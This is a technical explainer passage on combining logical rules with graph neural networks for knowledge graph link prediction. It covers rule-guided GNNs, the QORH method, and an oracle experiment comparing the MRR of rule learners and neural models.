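In *Rule-Guided Graph Neural Networks for Explainable Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) use rules during training. They were dissatisfied with the rules that programs extract from neural models because many of those rules have low confidence. One network followed the rule that two teams that play each other are the same team under different names.

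The network has no negative weights, and each of its simplest rules corresponds to a single weight. If the rule that an internship predicts a job has a confidence of 0.64, training penalises the network whenever the matching weight is below 0.64. If the network predicts every triple that scores at least 0.5, a weight of 0.64 makes an internship enough to predict a job. After training, a program reads the rules directly from the weights, without testing every possible rule.

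Wang and colleagues prove that these rules are sound, but not that they are complete, so the rules fully justify some of the network's predictions while others may have no rule. For example, three relations with a weight of 0.2 each could together bring a triple's score to 0.6, and no rule with one or two conditions would account for that prediction. The program also can't read off chains, such as the one from Anna through her university to Google, and would have to find them by a slower search through the candidates.

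Guiding the network with rules did not make it less accurate. On the first version of FB15k-237, its F1 score was 0.901 with guidance and 0.886 without, while on the fourth version it was 0.945 either way. Applying all the rules at every layer lowered the score on the first version from 0.901 to 0.834. These F1 scores depend on a sample of false triples and can't be compared with the MRR figures above. On most benchmarks, more than 90% of the extracted rules that Wang and colleagues examined had a confidence of at least 0.4.

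QORH, which Xu presented in October 2026, uses rules less directly. It learns rules with up to three body triples from the graph and selects at most four for each queried relation, based on their confidence, length, support and coverage of known facts. It turns each selected rule into a vector and uses these to adjust the vectors of the relations in the rules. Finally, a graph network starts at anna and passes messages along the stored triples, using the adjusted vectors and attention weights to score the candidates.

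In QORH, the rules explain only how they influenced the relations' vectors. The same four rules are used for every question about employers, so google could rank first for Anna even if none of them applied to her. Showing the rule with the highest confidence beside the answer would look like an AnyBURL explanation, but that rule would be much less closely connected to the score.

QORH had the highest MRR on 11 of the 12 benchmarks with new entities, and on all 12 that also had new relations. Removing the rules lowered its average MRR on the first set from 0.588 to 0.463, but most of this drop comes from three benchmarks. On one of them, the fourth version of WN18RR, the MRR fell from 0.679 to 0.128. RuleN reaches 0.624 there, which suggests that training went wrong. On the other nine benchmarks, the average fell from 0.595 to 0.548. Xu used a single random seed, so further runs would be needed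 to tell how much the rules contribute.

### Whether rules find answers that networks miss

Combining rules with networks would be most useful if each found answers that the other missed. Méroué and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by training ten neural models and two rule learners, AnyBURL and AMIE, 20 times each. For every query, they took the best rank that any run in a group gave to the right answer. They call this an oracle because choosing the best run in this way requires knowing the answer. The table shows the resulting MRR:

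| Group | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of each neural model | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus two runs of each rule learner | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All 240 runs | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Adding the rule learners made no visible difference. On FB15k-237, this could be partly because AnyBURL did poorly in this experiment. But on WN18RR, AnyBURL averaged 0.48, close to the tutorial's result, and adding it still didn't visibly help.

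The oracle makes all combinations look better than they are, because it picks the best run for each query even when that run was only lucky. If two runs each toss a coin to put the right answer first or second, each has an average MRR of 0.75. Choosing the better run for every query raises this to about 0.88, although neither run has learned anything that the other has not. NBFNet's MRR on FB15k-237 rises from an average of 0.41 to 0.58 when the oracle chooses among 20 runs, and some of that rise could also be due to luck. Even so, for about a third of the queries on each graph, no run of any model ranked the right answer first.

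Rule-based methods benefit less from this kind of luck because their rankings vary less between runs. AMIE gives the same result every time. Choosing the best of 20 AnyBURL runs raised the MRR only from 0.48 to 0.49 on WN18RR and from 0.30 to 0.31 on CoDEx-S, while ConvE's rose from 0.45 to 0.64 on CoDEx-S. Someone who has to justify a prediction benefits if running the program again is unlikely to change the answer. AnyBURL's rankings are less stable on FB15k-237, however, where its MRR rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

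The oracle can only choose among finished rankings, and Méroué and colleagues point out that a method that merges them could do better. One such method is the hybrid in which AnyBURL divides the candidates and NBFNet orders them. It improved on NBFNet even though it used the rules only to rank candidates with no supporting path lower. The oracle was not designed to measure the benefit of lowering those candidates, which is different from finding answers that every network has missed.
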